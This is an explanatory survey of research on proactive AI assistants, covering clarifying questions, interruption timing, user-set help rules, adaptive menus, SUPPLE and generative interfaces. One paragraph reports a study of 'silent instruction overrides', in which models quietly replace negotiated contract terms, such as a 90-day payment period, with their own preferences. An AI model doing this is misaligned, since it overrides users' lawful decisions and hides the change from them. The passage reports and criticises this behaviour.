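Developers often train language models by rewarding each reply by itself. This encourages a model to give a plausible answer immediately rather than ask a question, since a question leaves the user with nothing finished. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward to include what happens later in the conversation.

During training, the method tests a possible reply by having another language model play the user for a few more turns, then scores the whole exchange. The score rises if the task succeeds and if a third model judges the conversation engaging, and falls with the amount of text the user has to read and write. A question can therefore earn a high reward if it improves the result enough to outweigh the extra text. In effect, the simulation estimates the value of asking, which LookOut's designers had to enter by hand.

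One of Wu and colleagues' examples is a request for code that splits a text file into words. The original Llama-3.1-8B model immediately wrote code that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words such as "the", which the user hadn't requested. The retrained model first asked how the user wanted the text split, and its code then passed all the tests.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model on a different set of ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 52.84% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.44% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72.32% of the clear ones directly, compared with 95.60% for GPT-4o, so it asked for unnecessary clarification on more than a quarter of them. If a tenth of a user's questions were ambiguous, more than four in five of the model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much each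 question burdens the user and how bad a wrong answer would be.

In a study with 201 people writing documents, the retrained model, CollabLLM, raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%, compared with the original. It also did better than the original model when that model was told to ask questions. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". Some people had a similar but milder complaint about CollabLLM, which asked them to repeat information they had already provided.

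Research in 2026 has tried to make questions more selective by using *information gain*, which is how much an answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains models using this measure. Its simulated user gives a year when the model asks which year, but refuses to elaborate when the model only asks for "more details". That seems a sensible way to discourage vague questions. The instructions in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) let the model ask one short question about the user's intent, but forbid it to repeat itself or ask for anything it could look up with its tools.

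Information gain is an incomplete guide to what is worth asking, because a question is useful only if some answer would change what the system does. For example, if an assistant would book the same train whether the user is travelling for work or pleasure, finding out which reduces uncertainty but doesn't help the user. *AgentAbstain* takes this into account by pairing situations in which a model should hold back with similar ones in which it should act.

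### What a question does to the person answering it

Even a good question can have an effect that Horvitz's calculation leaves out. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half got a recommendation straight away. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers.

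Two of every three recommendations contained a deliberate mistake that broke one of the stated requirements. In one case, someone needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would rather install it themselves, and recommended a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by checking the recommendation against them.

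| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, when correct | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, when faulty | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more faulty ones. They also accepted more correct ones, by a similar amount, so they were still about as good at telling the two apart. Some of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations fit their preferences better, while the other group's matched only by chance.

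More worryingly, participants accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They seem to have taken the question as evidence that the assistant had dealt with that part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues found no significant change in general trust, so a survey about trust might have missed this effect.

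The study also makes user satisfaction weaker evidence that a model asks good questions. CollabLLM's users may have been happier partly because its questions made them feel understood. But Zheng and colleagues' participants were making imaginary decisions, and people spending their own money on a lock would probably check the delivery date more carefully.

### Silence, Ask and Assist

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, November 2026) examined the same three choices from the user's side. First, 14 people explored a website of data on fatal police use of force in the United States. They believed that an AI assistant was watching, but a researcher sent its messages. The researcher stepped in 70 times without being asked, and participants took up the help 38 times.

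Khan and colleagues used these sessions to define three modes: Silence, Ask and Assist. In Ask, the assistant checks whether the user wants help before giving it. For example, when one participant read out a label and added "whatever that means", the researcher asked whether they wanted an explanation, and the participant said no. In Assist, the assistant helps immediately.

They then built a working assistant, SpotMe. Every 15 seconds, it sends GPT-5.4 the last half-minute of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. The model considers how strong the evidence is, how useful its help would be, what might go wrong if it stays silent, and how disruptive stepping in would be. These are close to the quantities in Horvitz's formula, but the model weighs them in words. If a user says that 70% of incidents involved Black people but the chart shows 35%, the evidence is strong and the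 correction is brief, so SpotMe should choose Assist.

After trying SpotMe, sixteen people set a limit on how much it could do. Seven chose Assist, which still allowed it to ask or stay silent. Four chose Ask and two chose Silence. The other three wanted different settings for different situations, such as more help with an unfamiliar subject.

One person who chose Assist thought answering a question every time would be "tedious and annoying", and preferred to ignore help they didn't need. This fits the formula, because if ignoring an unwanted suggestion takes a couple of seconds, answering a question can easily take more time than the mistake it prevents. People who preferred Ask often wanted to finish their own thought first. For them, an unwanted answer could do more harm than wasting a few seconds, because once they had read it, they could no longer work out the problem for themselves.

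A participant who chose silence still wanted SpotMe to speak up if they were completely misreading the data. In the formula, the gain from helping is then so large that even a modest probability justifies an interruption.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Before they could see SpotMe's reasons for staying silent, some participants thought it was slow or waiting for a question. SpotMe has a panel that lists occasions when it decided to stay silent and explains why, much as LookOut's red tick showed when it would have acted. All 16 participants rated the panel as helpful for understanding SpotMe's decisions, though they didn't always agree with the decisions they understood. The panel also didn't fully explain how SpotMe judged someone's state of mind, and one participant asked, "How would it know I'm confused?"

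Nine people let SpotMe use the screen, their speech, and the mouse and keyboard, but four of them limited it to Ask or Silence. A product that treats permission to observe as a request for frequent help would misjudge what those four wanted. However, participants made these choices at the end of a 90-minute session on a researcher's computer, and people might choose differently after a month with SpotMe on their own machines.

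### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies also publish rules about how far a model should go beyond the words of a request. Suppose a user tells an assistant to move a budget meeting to Friday afternoon, when the user has a flight. An assistant that reads the request too literally will schedule the meeting during the flight, while one that reads it too liberally might change the flight. The assistant should probably point out the conflict and ask what the user wants to do.

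OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* already included the aim that models understand users' goals and clarify uncertain details. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions to use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

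According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's updated Model Spec has a subsection on using context, such as earlier conversations and stored memories, to work out what people want. The Spec also limits how freely a model can interpret a request. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. One of the Spec's values is human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. Changing a user's flight without asking would fit poorly with that value.

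Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and takes precedence over its other guidance for them. It asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to respect their right to make their own decisions. OpenAI wants much the same thing, but its announcement puts more emphasis on the danger of being too literal.

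OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026), and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. The rules may also give limited help with difficult requests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do when those reasons conflict.

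Reading a request too liberally can be especially harmful when the model doesn't tell the user. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tests 15 models for "silent instruction overrides" on clear, lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties have already negotiated. If a model decides that a 90-day payment period is unfair to the supplier and writes 30 days instead, the user has no reason to look for the change and may send the contract without noticing it.

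## Timing help so that it does not interrupt

Suppose a programmer is halfway through a calculation when an assistant points out, correctly, that a variable elsewhere in the file has the wrong name. The tip saves 30 seconds of searching later, but it takes 15 seconds to read, and the programmer needs another 45 to find their place again, so they lose 30 seconds overall. If the tip had appeared when they next ran the program, they would have had no calculation to return to and would have gained 15 seconds.

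Psychologists call the time it takes to get back into a task the *resumption lag*. In three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. They explain this by proposing that the memory of a suspended goal fades unless people can keep rehearsing it, which is hard while concentrating on something else. A one-line summary should therefore disrupt the user's work less than a page of code, even without counting the time spent reading.

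The action threshold does not account for interruption because it is based on the assumption that wanted help is always beneficial. Even when a system is certain of the user's goal, it could do better to wait.

### Weighing interruption against delay

Waiting can also do harm, especially if the information is urgent. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed a rule for deciding when to tell someone about a new email. It starts with the expected cost of alerting the user now:

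*ECA* = Σ *p*(*F*) × *C*(*F*)

Here *F* is a possible state of the user's attention, such as focused writing or browsing, *p*(*F*) is its probability, and *C*(*F*) is the loss from interrupting someone in that state. The sum covers all the states.

The expected value of the alert is the loss from delay that it prevents:

*EVTA* = *w* × Σ *p*(*H*) × *d*(*H*)

*H* is a possible level of urgency, *p*(*H*) is its probability, and *d*(*H*) is the loss for each minute of delay. The expected wait, *w*, is how long it would take the user to see the message without an alert. The net expected value is then

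*NEVA* = *EVTA* − *ECA*

and the system should alert the user if this is above zero.

Suppose a user loses 10 seconds for each minute an urgent message is delayed, and nothing if the message isn't urgent. They lose 120 seconds if interrupted while concentrating and 15 if interrupted while browsing.

| Situation | Loss prevented by an alert | Expected cost of interrupting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
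| 30% chance the message is urgent, 80% chance the user is concentrating, 30 minutes until they check their email | 90 seconds | 99 seconds | Wait |
| The same message ten minutes later, with a 20% chance the user is concentrating | 60 seconds | 36 seconds | Alert |
| 90% chance the message is urgent, 80% chance the user is concentrating, 30 minutes until they check | 270 seconds | 99 seconds | Alert |

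If the system will hold a message until the user's next break, the expected wait is the time until that break. If the break is two minutes away, even the message that is 90% likely to be urgent should wait, because the delay loses the user only 18 seconds. A system can also combine several messages into one alert. Their total value then has to outweigh only one interruption, although a longer alert takes more attention.

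Horvitz and colleagues estimated the user's attention from evidence such as the calendar, sounds in the room, and mouse and keyboard activity. To estimate urgency, they trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails. It used signs such as whether a message was sent only to the user or contained the phrase "as soon as possible". When one of the researchers rated the urgency of 200 emails, the ratings correlated with the system's estimates at 0.9. This is encouraging for estimating urgency, though it comes from one person's inbox. The researchers built the attention model by hand, and were still looking for good ways to measure how much interruptions disrupt people.

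The rule is harder to apply to suggestions than to email. An email stays in the inbox until the user looks, but a suggestion that the system holds back may never reach them, or may arrive after they have solved the problem. The loss from delay also may not build up steadily. Advice on how to start a function becomes useless once the user has written it, while a warning about a bug may be just as useful an hour later. Recent research systems mostly avoid these calculations and use simple events, such as a pause in typing, as signs of a good time to help.

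### Pauses and natural breaks

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, tested several of these signs with Codellaborator, a programming assistant built on GPT-4. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, using a different version of the assistant each time. One version responded only to requests. Another could also send messages and edit code without being asked. The full version did all this and also showed its actions with a visible cursor and attached its conversations to the relevant lines of code.

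The proactive versions checked whether to offer help when the user had done nothing for 30 seconds, on the theory that people have attention to spare when they are idle. Participants said they had often stopped typing because they were thinking through a problem, and that they preferred to ask for help only if they couldn't solve it themselves.

Offers of help worked better after participants had pasted in several lines of code or run their program. Both actions suggest that someone has finished one step and is about to start another. Participants were also much more open to help while debugging than while writing planned code. Debugging accounted for about a quarter of all interactions, but Pu and colleagues counted only four disruptions during it, compared with 18 during planned coding.

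Even at a natural break, a message isn't useful if it offers nothing specific. When participants finished a block of code, the assistant often acknowledged it and asked whether they needed anything else. Participants ignored about half of these offers.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested offering help at natural breaks in everyday work. For five days, 15 professional developers worked on their own projects in Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, with an assistant that suggested improvements to their code. The suggestions appeared at three points: when a developer gave the editor's AI an ambiguous instruction, when they rejected an edit it had proposed, and when they made a commit, which records a finished set of changes in the project's history.

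The assistant intervened 229 times. Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers made after commits, compared with 31% of the 39 made after rejected edits. They actively dismissed 62% of the offers after rejected edits, and one participant compared these offers to advertising. Kuo and colleagues think developers were more receptive after a commit because they had finished writing and were ready to evaluate their work. Someone who has just rejected an edit usually still has a problem to solve, and may already know how they want to solve it.

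This is good evidence that timing matters, but the offers being compared also differed in content and in where they appeared. Opening a suggestion also doesn't mean accepting it. The 35 offers after ambiguous instructions had an engagement rate of 46%, which is too close to the rate for commits to tell which moment is better.

An error is a promising time to help because the user has stopped to look at the result, and the error is evidence of a problem. But while three of Codellaborator's users welcomed immediate help after an error, two worried that the assistant would introduce more errors and make debugging harder.

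AI agents have created another kind of break, since people often have to wait briefly while an agent works. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) examines whether an interface can use these waits to show information about the task. Interrupting then may do less harm because the user is already waiting. But some people will use the time to plan their next step, so a system that treats every wait as free time could repeat Codellaborator's mistake with pauses.

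### Letting users set the rules

Users may know in advance what help they will want and when. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor in which they could create their own AI "thought partners". Participants chose each partner's role, the events that could trigger it, and a plain-language rule for when it should help. One participant created a partner to make their writing more businesslike and told it to step in at the end of a sentence if the language was too casual.

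A five-second pause, the end of a sentence or a text selection could trigger a language model to compare the draft and the last 15 seconds of typing with the users' rules. The model then chose zero, one or two partners. Each partner first appeared as a small tag beside the text, and the tag faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

Over a week, participants completed 66 writing sessions and received 1,100 offers, about one per minute of writing. They ignored 58% of the offers. The table compares how often people responded to different signals in three of the studies.

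| Who received the offer | Signal | Offers that led to engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Students programming | Pasted several lines of code | 73% |
| Students programming | Wrote a comment in the code | 69% |
| Students programming | Ran the program | 67% |
| Professional developers | Made a commit | 52% |
| Professional developers | Gave the AI an ambiguous instruction | 46% |
| Professional developers | Rejected an AI edit | 31% |
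| Employees writing | Selected text | 65% |
| Employees writing | Finished a sentence | 44% |
| Employees writing | Paused for five seconds | 36% |

The percentages are most useful for comparing signals within a study, because the studies measured success differently. Zhang's and Kuo's teams counted an offer as successful if the user opened it, whereas Pu and colleagues required a more active response, such as replying or using the code. High engagement can also hide false alarms. Some students wrote comments only as notes to themselves, and found it distracting when Codellaborator treated them as instructions. Selecting text did well as a signal in the writing study partly because it is close to asking for help.

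Offers triggered by pauses did worst among the writers, even though the system checked their rules before making an offer. Most participants didn't expect triggers to reliably indicate need. They turned on all three triggers for 31 of their 54 partners and relied on the written rules to decide when help was appropriate. A rule can specify different responses to a pause after an unsupported claim and a pause after a finished argument, but the model still has to recognise the difference and judge whether the writer wants to fix the problem now.

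Participants ignored most of the offers but rated their timing 7.85 out of 10 on average. They liked that the tags were small, stayed out of the main text, and disappeared if the writer kept typing. However, participants had to predict their needs before they started writing, and they used 35 of the partners in only one session. One participant also recalled a moment when a partner should have offered help but didn't.

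Many people won't want to write rules for every task. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) describes a coding agent that instead learns from feedback when to stay silent and how to present its suggestions. Codellaborator did a very simple version of this. Each time a user ignored an offer made while they were idle, it waited another 30 seconds before the next one. That reduces unwanted offers but doesn't help the system tell whether an idle user is stuck or thinking.

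Good timing also depends on the user's experience. In *Pro²Assist* (2026), 20 people tested an assistant that guided them through practical tasks. Some noticed it interrupting mid-step but didn't mind, because it was usually giving them the next instruction early. One person who already knew the task was more annoyed by waiting for instructions on a short, simple step. An assistant that is always cautious about interrupting could therefore frustrate experienced users by helping too late.

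Deciding when to help is even harder in a group, because one message takes several people's attention. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) asks participants in real group conversations when an AI should have contributed. It accepts more than one good moment and treats lasting disagreement as a real difference in preferences. Even a perfect model of each person wouldn't settle whose preference matters most.

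### Whether the help is worth the interruption

These studies give some support to Siegler's point that people often don't know what to ask for. One of the writers got a suggestion that linked a memory problem to the behaviour of a database, which they had never considered. A developer in the JetBrains study learned that loading a file could cause an error they hadn't expected from the instructions they were following.

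In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the benefits of proactive help in a randomised experiment with 65 students. Each student programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants, in random order. All the assistants used GPT-4o. The standard proactive version offered up to three suggestions when the user had been idle for five seconds, but waited at least 20 seconds between offers. It also offered help immediately if the program produced an error. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the user could expand.

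Another version could also show how a suggestion would change the code. The "persistent" version cut the wait between offers to five seconds, increased the number of suggestions to five, and dropped some of the model's instructions.

| Proactive assistant | Increase in tests passed, compared with the chatbot | Users who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With previews of changes | 12.1% | 80% |
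| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three versions improved performance, but fewer than half of the people who used the persistent version preferred it, and many found it distracting or annoying. A company that measured only completed work might consider the persistent version a success and not expect people to turn it off. The experiment doesn't show how much of the annoyance came from timing, because the persistent version also changed the quantity and guidance of the suggestions.

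It also probably overstates the benefit of proactivity itself. The proactive assistants could see the user's code, but the ordinary chatbot couldn't, so students had to copy in or describe whatever they wanted it to consider. Some students praised the proactive assistant for having more context. A chatbot that could see the code but waited for a question might have produced some of the same gains.

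Codellaborator allows a closer comparison because its request-only version was part of the same code editor. People spent about 19 seconds on each of the assistant's responses with the proactive versions, compared with 34.5 seconds with the request-only version, but they didn't finish their programs significantly faster. They rated disruption on a seven-point scale, giving the request-only version 1.56, the basic proactive version 4.61 and the full version 3.78. Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible cursor and attached conversations reduced disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions wasn't statistically significant.

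The JetBrains study also found that developers responded more quickly to unrequested suggestions. They took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy one, compared with 101 seconds when they had started the conversation. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of efficiency, but the unrequested suggestions were more often changes developers could apply directly, while the requested ones included more example code they had to adapt. Developers may also have checked the unrequested suggestions less carefully, which would be worrying because only 27% of participants considered the assistant's suggestions reliable.

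The evidence supports offering some unrequested help, but it gives much less reason to offer it immediately. Someone whose code lacks an error check can learn about it after a commit just as well as in the middle of a line. Interrupting them makes sense when waiting would do real harm, for example if they are about to delete the only copy of a file.

### What happens after the first week

None of the four main studies followed people for much more than a week, and in the two laboratory experiments people used each assistant for no more than half an hour. That is long enough to find out whether a suggestion is annoying, but not whether people will still read the suggestions in three months. The studies' participants were students, or professionals who already used AI tools regularly.

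The JetBrains study provides a hint, though it is hard to interpret. The number of computers on which people actively used the assistant fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth, while the rate at which people opened suggestions stayed about the same. Kuo and colleagues take the steady rate as evidence that repeated exposure didn't make the suggestions less useful, but it could also have stayed steady because the people who disliked them had stopped taking part. The usage data was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match it to the survey answers, and some people may have left for reasons unrelated to the assistant. More encouragingly, eight participants kept using it after the required five days.

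The writers became more satisfied over the week, perhaps because they learned how to set up useful partners. But they had agreed to complete at least four sessions and received $140 for taking part, so the study doesn't show whether they would have kept using the partners otherwise. In *Need Help?*, participants couldn't turn the proactive assistant off, and several asked for control over when it was active.

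People who get used to an assistant may learn which suggestions deserve attention, or they may learn to ignore all of them. Either would make the assistant less annoying, but only the first would keep it useful. The two are especially hard to tell apart with tags that fade on their own, because the writer keeps typing in both cases.

*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) followed 31 people for 28 days to test highly personal AI feedback designed to encourage exercise. The benefit to their performance lasted for four weeks, but their faster rate of improvement began to disappear after two, a change that a one-week study would have missed. Participants described getting used to the feedback. The same pattern may not apply to help with code or writing, which is quite different from fitness encouragement.

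Researchers could also learn a lot by taking the help away. In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) recorded people's computer use for two weeks to study how email notifications, and having them turned off, affected how people kept track of new messages. Researchers could similarly turn off a proactive assistant after several months and record who turns it back on, who misses problems it would have caught, and who gets more done without it.

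## Rearranging or generating the screen for each user

An interface can also help without sending the user a message, by putting the command they probably need next within easy reach. Nothing pops up, so a wrong guess doesn't break their concentration the way a badly timed tip does, but it can still slow them down if it moves something they already knew how to find.

Software can change the screen for each user by moving or hiding controls. In Microsoft Office 2000, menus first opened in a short version. To see the other commands, users had to hold the mouse over the menu for a few seconds or click an arrow. A command they picked from the long menu appeared in the short one next time, and disappeared from it again if they stopped using it.

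Another method, called a *split interface*, is to *copy* the controls the user will probably need into a marked area and leave everything else where it was. The Windows XP Start menu, for example, had an area that filled up with shortcuts to the programs someone used most. The most ambitious method is to *generate* the whole interface, choosing both the controls and their arrangement for one person or task.

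### Menus that rearrange themselves

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) had 27 students use three kinds of menu, each with up to four commands in a section at the top and the rest below a line. In the static menu, the top four never changed. In the adaptable menu, users picked them. In the adaptive menu, the software picked two commands the user had selected often and two they had selected recently, and it could swap one after every selection. A command that moved to the top section no longer appeared below the line.

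The order of the selections came from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word. The researchers replaced the command names with cities, drinks and occupations so that knowing Word would not help. Participants made the same 200 selections twice with each menu, and the results came from the second round. They could customise the adaptable menu between rounds.

| Menu | Average time, all 27 people | Average time, the 22 who customised properly | People who liked it best |
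|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 |
| Adaptable | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 |
| Adaptive | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 |

The adaptive menu was about 8% slower than the static one. But the static menu was unrealistically good, because the researchers had filled its top section with the four commands that would come up most often in the test, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. In the first round, when the top section of the adaptable menu was still empty, people took 411 seconds with it and 354 with the adaptive menu. An adaptive menu may therefore be better than an ordinary one that nobody has customised, although this one had the advantage of starting with the same four commands as the static menu.

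People did as well with menus they had customised as with the ideal static menu. The times in the table exclude the average of 142 seconds they spent customising. After allowing for practice, customising saved roughly 80 seconds per 200 selections, so the office assistant would have recovered the time within about two months.

Five people customised badly or not at all. Four of them had used the adaptable menu first, so they hadn't yet seen from the other menus why it helps to have common commands at the top. Making customisation easy is therefore not enough if people don't know what they would gain.

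Fifteen people found the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and several complained that it was inconsistent. Others liked it, and one said such menus are fast "before you know where things are really", which is when rearrangement does the least harm.

### When an adaptive area saves time

Suppose a command takes 3 seconds by the usual route. In the adaptive area it takes 1 second, plus 0.4 seconds to check whether the command is there. The *accuracy* of the area, *a*, is the share of the time that it contains the command the user needs. If the user always checks it first, the average time in seconds is

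0.4 + *a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 3 = 3.4 − 2*a*

This is less than 3 seconds when the accuracy is above 20%. Now suppose the software makes room for the predicted commands by moving others, and the usual route slows to 4 seconds because things aren't where the user expects. The average becomes

0.4 + *a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 4 = 4.4 − 3*a*

and the accuracy has to be above about 47% before the user saves any time.

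| Accuracy | Average time if the rest of the screen stays put | Average time if rearrangement slows the usual route |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| 30% | 2.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| 50% | 2.4 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 70% | 2.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

Copying also has a larger advantage than the table shows. Someone who finds the predictions useless can ignore a separate area and go back to taking 3 seconds. That isn't possible with a rearranged toolbar, because their usual route has changed.

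*Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) compared three adaptive interfaces in Microsoft Word. The split interface copied predicted buttons to an extra toolbar. The moving interface moved buttons from pop-up menus to the main toolbar, pushing the other buttons aside. The third left everything in place but highlighted the predicted buttons in magenta. In theory, the moving interface should have saved the most clicks, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach.

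In the first experiment, 26 people completed flowcharts, sorted quotations and edited posters. The times varied too much to show which design was faster overall. Participants rated the split interface significantly higher than Word's ordinary toolbars, but not the moving one. They found the highlighting distracting.

The second experiment used a simpler task to measure speed. Eight experienced users pressed whichever button the screen showed them, and the predictions were either 30% or 70% accurate. The users were significantly faster with the split interface than with ordinary toolbars, while the improvement with the moving interface fell just short of statistical significance. When a button was available in both places, people used the copy 81% of the time at 30% accuracy and 93% of the time at 70% accuracy.

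Gajos and colleagues attribute the split interface's success to its stability, which is plausible and fits the calculation. However, copying buttons and moving them did not differ significantly in speed in the second experiment, and some participants preferred moving because the promoted buttons stayed close to their original positions. With the extra toolbar, they had to look in two places.

How often the interface changes also seems to matter. Gajos and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which menus that changed at most once a session improved both speed and satisfaction. Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menu moved commands in much the same way but could change after every click, so people had little chance to learn where commands were.

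### Accuracy or predictability

A simple rule, such as showing the most recently used commands, is easy for users to understand. A machine-learning model might predict the next command more accurately, but in ways users can't anticipate. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested whether predictability or accuracy matters more.

Twenty-three people had to find 60 buttons in each of four versions of Word with an extra toolbar of eight buttons. In the predictable versions, the toolbar held the eight buttons the participant had used most recently. In the others, the buttons changed at random, but the researchers set the sequence in advance so that the toolbar still contained the right button 50% or 70% of the time. Participants rated each version from 1 to 7.

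| | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Predictable, 50% accurate | Predictable, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 196 seconds | 176 seconds | 199 seconds | 177 seconds |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| "Useful" | 3.36 | 4.77 | 3.73 | 4.77 |
| "Frustrating" | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| "In control" | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |

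Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% cut the time by about 10% and made people more likely to use the toolbar. Predictability had no significant effect on either, which surprised the researchers. It did make people feel more in control and gave them a better idea of when the toolbar would contain what they needed.

Eye tracking suggested that this knowledge helped somewhat. With the random toolbar, people looked in the area first and failed to find the button 41% of the time, close to the 40% expected by chance. With the predictable toolbar, this fell to 34%. In the earlier example, at 50% accuracy, a user who could tell in advance when the area had the right command would average 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 for one who always checked. However, the eye-tracking sample was small, and the saving was too small to show up in the overall times.

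Gajos and colleagues conclude that an opaque algorithm can be worth using if it is much more accurate than a simple one. That is reasonable for eight buttons in a corner of the screen, because the rest of Word stayed where it was. Even with the random version, users had a predictable way to do everything.

### SUPPLE: finding the layout with the lowest cost

Gajos and Weld (2004) describe SUPPLE, a system that generates entire interfaces by treating layout as an optimisation problem. A programmer specifies what users must be able to control, but not how the controls should look. One specification covers a classroom with three lights, a ventilator, a projector and a screen. In it, each light has a power switch and a brightness from 0 to 10, and SUPPLE chooses whether to show the brightness as a slider, a list or a number with up and down buttons. SUPPLE also needs the screen size, the types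 of control available on the device and a record of which controls the person has used.

It then looks for the layout that would have taken the least effort to use for everything in that record. Its basic cost function is

cost(*R*, *T*) = Σ [ *N*(*R*, *e*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ) + *M*(*R*(*e*ᵢ)) ]

*R* is a possible layout, *T* is the record of use, and *e*ᵢ is the *i*th item the person adjusted. *N* estimates the effort of reaching that item from the previous one, for example by opening a tab. *M* estimates the effort of adjusting the item with the type of control the layout provides. The sum covers every step in the record, so the items a person uses most have the greatest influence on the result.

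Suppose the screen is too small for three sliders, one for each light. One layout gives each light its own tab with a slider. Adjusting a slider takes 1 unit of effort, and changing tabs takes 2. Another layout shows all three lights at once, with small buttons that take 2 units per adjustment. If someone makes 30 adjustments and changes lights only 3 times, the tabs take 36 units and the buttons take 60. If they change lights 20 times, the tabs take 70 and the buttons still take 60. The better layout depends on the person's habits, even though the room and the screen are the same.

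An interface can have far too many possible layouts to check one by one. A stereo controller in Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock's *Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces with Supple* (2010) had about 3 × 10¹⁷. SUPPLE builds a layout piece by piece and abandons it as soon as even the best way to finish it would score worse than the best complete layout found so far. The search usually takes less than a second, although the hardest case took over a minute.

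The result is optimal only according to the cost function, which is hard to get right. The 2010 version uses nearly 50 factors to describe what people like in a layout, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each one. A user might prefer sliders, but not if they take up so much room that other controls have to go in separate tabs. *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008) describes a companion system, Arnauld, that learns these weights by asking the user to choose between two designs 40 to 55 times.

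The best results came from a version that first tested how well each person could point, drag and click, then minimised the time they would need. Eleven people with motor impairments were 26% faster with these interfaces than with the manufacturers' defaults, and made 73% fewer errors. For one of them, an IT consultant who controlled a trackball with his chin, the personalised layout closed nearly half the performance gap with the able-bodied participants. Standard layouts suit most people reasonably well but suited these users badly, so they had much more to gain.

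The designers of SUPPLE also worried about stability. Gajos and Weld warn that frequent changes to a layout can be distracting, and the 2010 system can add a penalty for unfamiliarity:

cost(*R*, *T*) + *α* × *D*(*R*, *R*₀)

*R*₀ is a layout the person already knows, *D* measures how much the new one differs from it, and *α*, which users can adjust, sets how much this difference matters. SUPPLE uses a split interface to adapt to changes from one task to the next. For example, if someone keeps changing the page orientation, which takes four clicks in one print window, SUPPLE copies that setting to the front of the window and leaves the original where it was.

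### Screens written by language models

SUPPLE can only lay out functions that a programmer has already built and described, but a language model can also write the functions, starting from an ordinary request. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026) calls this a "stochastic continuation" of the older approach, because chance affects what the model produces.

In *Generative UI* (2026), Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues at Google describe a system that turns almost any request into a working web page. In an early prototype, the model received the request along with about 3,000 words of instructions to decide what kind of interactive application would suit the user, plan the content, search the web for facts, list about 12 possible features and discard the weak ones. The model then wrote the page as a single file of code. Other programs corrected common faults, such as icons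 that didn't exist, before the user's browser displayed the page.

One example in the instructions is a visitor to Singapore who wants a sightseeing run of up to 10 kilometres from their hotel. The model should produce a map that shows one to three routes, marks the sights and lets the visitor switch between routes. With a written list of sights, the visitor would have to work out the distances.

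The same instructions tell the model to build an application even when a sentence would do. Under them, a user who asks what time it is should get a working clock, perhaps with the time in other cities. One of Google's test prompts was "is 897 prime?", which "no" answers completely. Such a system could misjudge what users want even if every page it makes is attractive and correct.

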